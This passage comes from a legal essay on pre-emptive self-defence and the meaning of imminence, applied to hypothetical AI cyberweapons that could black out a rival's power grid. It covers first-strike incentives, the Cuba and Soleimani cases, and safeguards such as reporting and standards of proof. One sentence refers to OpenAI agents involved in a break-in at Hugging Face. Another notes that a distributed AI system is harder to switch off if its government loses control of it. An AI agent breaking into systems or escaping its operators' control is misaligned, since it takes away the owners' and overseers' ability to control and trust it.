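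States have no police to call, and a permanent member can veto action by the Security Council, so this reply is weaker between governments than between neighbours. But it is stronger than usual in the data-centre case, because B's government, its electricity company and the cloud provider could each stop the system, and A may be able to reach them within the hour.

Feith's historical examples support his case less than he thinks. He asks when the attack on Pearl Harbor became imminent. The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii in late November 1941 with orders to attack, although Japan could still recall it. Under the last-window reading, the United States could have had a good claim to intercept the fleet at sea, if it had known. The example is an argument against waiting for the first bomb, but it has little bearing on Iran, where nobody identified a comparable order.

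He also praises President Kennedy for not waiting until Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some advisers wanted, and his government based its legal argument on a decision of the Organization of American States, not on self-defence. The blockade gave the Soviet Union time to back down, so the crisis is at least as good an example of why a state should look for measures short of bombing.

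States will probably ignore a strict rule if they believe their existence is at stake. In *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law*, Dill asks whether law can restrain such a state. She contrasts an emergency in which law imposes absolute limits, which courts can enforce, with one in which the sovereign decides what is necessary. She finds elements of both in international law. The International Court of Justice was also indecisive in 1996, when it declined to say whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake.

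Most attacks on a power grid would not threaten a state's survival. A rule can also be useful even if governments sometimes break it, because it affects whether allies lend a state their airfields and what consequences the state faces afterwards. Writing an exception for the most desperate cases into the ordinary rule would let governments use that exception in cases that are not desperate.

O'Connell and Feith agree that imminence is no use as a standard, but O'Connell would have states wait for the attack, while Feith would leave the decision to the president. Anyone who finds both answers unacceptable has to find a workable version of imminence.

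### When both sides think the window is closing

So far only A has been deciding whether to strike. Now suppose that neither government wants a war, but A and B each have a data centre with an AI system that could black out the other's grid in five minutes. Each could also destroy the other's data centre, and whoever strikes first disables the other side's system.

Suppose a state loses 100 if it is struck first and 20 if it strikes first, through lost trade, angry allies and whatever retaliation gets through. If neither side strikes, neither loses anything. A government that waits therefore faces an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability that the other side is about to strike, so it does better by striking first whenever that probability is above 20 per cent.

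| Situation | Chance that the other side strikes | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Tuesday, after A puts its aircraft on alert | 30% | 30 | 20 |
| Monday, if a looser rule makes striking first cheaper | 10% | 10 | 8 |

On Monday both sides wait. On Tuesday A puts its aircraft on alert as a precaution. B notices, raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack to 30 per cent, and now has a reason to strike. A can work this out, which gives it a reason to strike first. By Tuesday evening there may be a war that neither government wanted on Monday, even though both calculated correctly. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in the nuclear age as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

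The last row shows how the law could make things worse. If other governments accept the wider reading, they will punish a first strike less, and the penalty might fall from 20 to 8. Monday's suspicion of 10 per cent would then be enough to prompt a strike. Each side also knows that the other is more willing to strike, so its own estimate of the chance of attack rises.

The effect of a wider reading of imminence depends on how much legal doubts deter states from using force. The quick support that some allies gave Operation Epic Fury suggests that a powerful state may face few consequences for acting on a doubtful legal case. If so, war would be about as likely under a looser rule as under a strict one.

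The wider reading also leads to a contradiction. If capability and hostility are enough to justify a strike, two hostile states that can attack each other could both lawfully bomb each other at the same time. But a state has no right of self-defence against an opponent that is lawfully defending itself. The two strikes therefore cannot both be lawful self-defence, and the wider reading gives no way to tell which state is the aggressor.

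Requiring clear commitment avoids the absurdity, because on Monday neither side has decided to attack and so neither may strike. If B orders an attack on Tuesday because A's aircraft are on alert, B acts unlawfully unless A had already decided to attack. A may then be able to respond to B's order. The requirement works only if governments can tell an alert from an order, which is difficult when an AI system could receive and carry out the order within minutes.

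B might try to protect itself by programming its system to attack A's grid if A's aircraft cross the border. This resembles a logic bomb, but A controls the trigger. There will be no attack as long as A keeps its aircraft on its own side of the border, so A cannot cite this instruction as a reason to send them across.

Technical changes could help more than legal ones. If B keeps copies of its system in five places, A cannot disarm B by bombing one of them and would need a far larger first strike. The same would be true for B if A spread out its own system. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines partly for this reason. But a system spread across five sites is also harder for anyone to switch off if its own government loses control of it.

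### Safeguards that might limit the damage

States could accept a wider reading of imminence and add conditions to make it harder to abuse. Article 51 already contains one, the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Eleven states publicly reported their operations against Islamic State in Syria, though O'Meara notes that some participants did not.

The Soleimani case suggests that reporting achieves little. The strike took place on 3 January 2020. The American letter to the Council followed on 8 January, according to The Daily Signal's *Here's Why the Killing of Suleimani Was Legal*. Talmon and Heipertz (2020) point out that the letter did not mention an imminent attack or pre-emptive self-defence, although officials had mostly talked about these at home. They suggest that officials spoke of imminence for a domestic audience, in the argument over the president's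 power to go to war.

The Council could ask states to report what attack they expected, who they expected to carry it out, why they thought it was close and what alternatives they had tried. In 2018 Brazil and Mexico called for improvements in how the Council handles these letters. Reporting these details would not delay a strike, but officials who know they will have to provide them may ask harder questions beforehand.

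Publishing the evidence would go further. Oakley, who wants a looser test than most, still says a state owes the world a thorough public explanation, including the intelligence it relied on. Governments often disclose less than they promise. Britain's prime minister told Parliament there was "clear evidence" against Reyaad Khan, but the government never produced it. The Daily Signal defends secrecy on the usual ground that disclosure in the Soleimani case could have cut off valuable sources inside Iran.

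That defence may be weaker for AI. An informant in Tehran could die if his reports became public, but releasing a computer log usually puts no one's life at risk. A could keep the records of the system's intrusions into its grid and let independent experts examine them, much as METR's investigators read the records of OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. A would still want to hide how it had intercepted B's orders, and those orders would probably be its best evidence of commitment.

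A higher standard of proof is more promising, because it applies before the strike. States might require clear and convincing evidence, from at least two independent sources, that someone has decided to attack. A's officials could test the evidence against that standard if they had six hours to prepare, but with five minutes they would have no time to do so and would probably accept the software's output.

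Another option is to reserve the wider reading for catastrophic attacks, so that a state could not use it against a brief blackout or a theft of data. This would rule out many weak claims. But governments that want to use force tend to describe the danger as catastrophic, and nobody can disprove such a description in a few minutes. The limit would also permit early force in the cases where a tiny probability looks most alarming. The limit is useful only when combined with proof of an identified attack.

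Keeping time as a separate condition would restrain governments most. A would have to show that the attack was near as well as that force was necessary, and could not use the scale of the harm to make up for a vague date. Unlike the other safeguards, this one does not depend on anyone else reacting in time, because a government complies by not striking. A state that can block the attack within a minute would lose almost nothing by waiting, but if A's only weapon takes six hours, A may have to let the attack happen.

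In a crisis lasting minutes, the time condition is the only one of these that could bind governments as it stands. The standard of proof could also bind them if they turned it into standing orders in peacetime. Such orders might let a duty officer disconnect the grid from outside networks on a single detector's alarm, but require a second source and a minister's approval before any aircraft took off or any software damaged machines in B.
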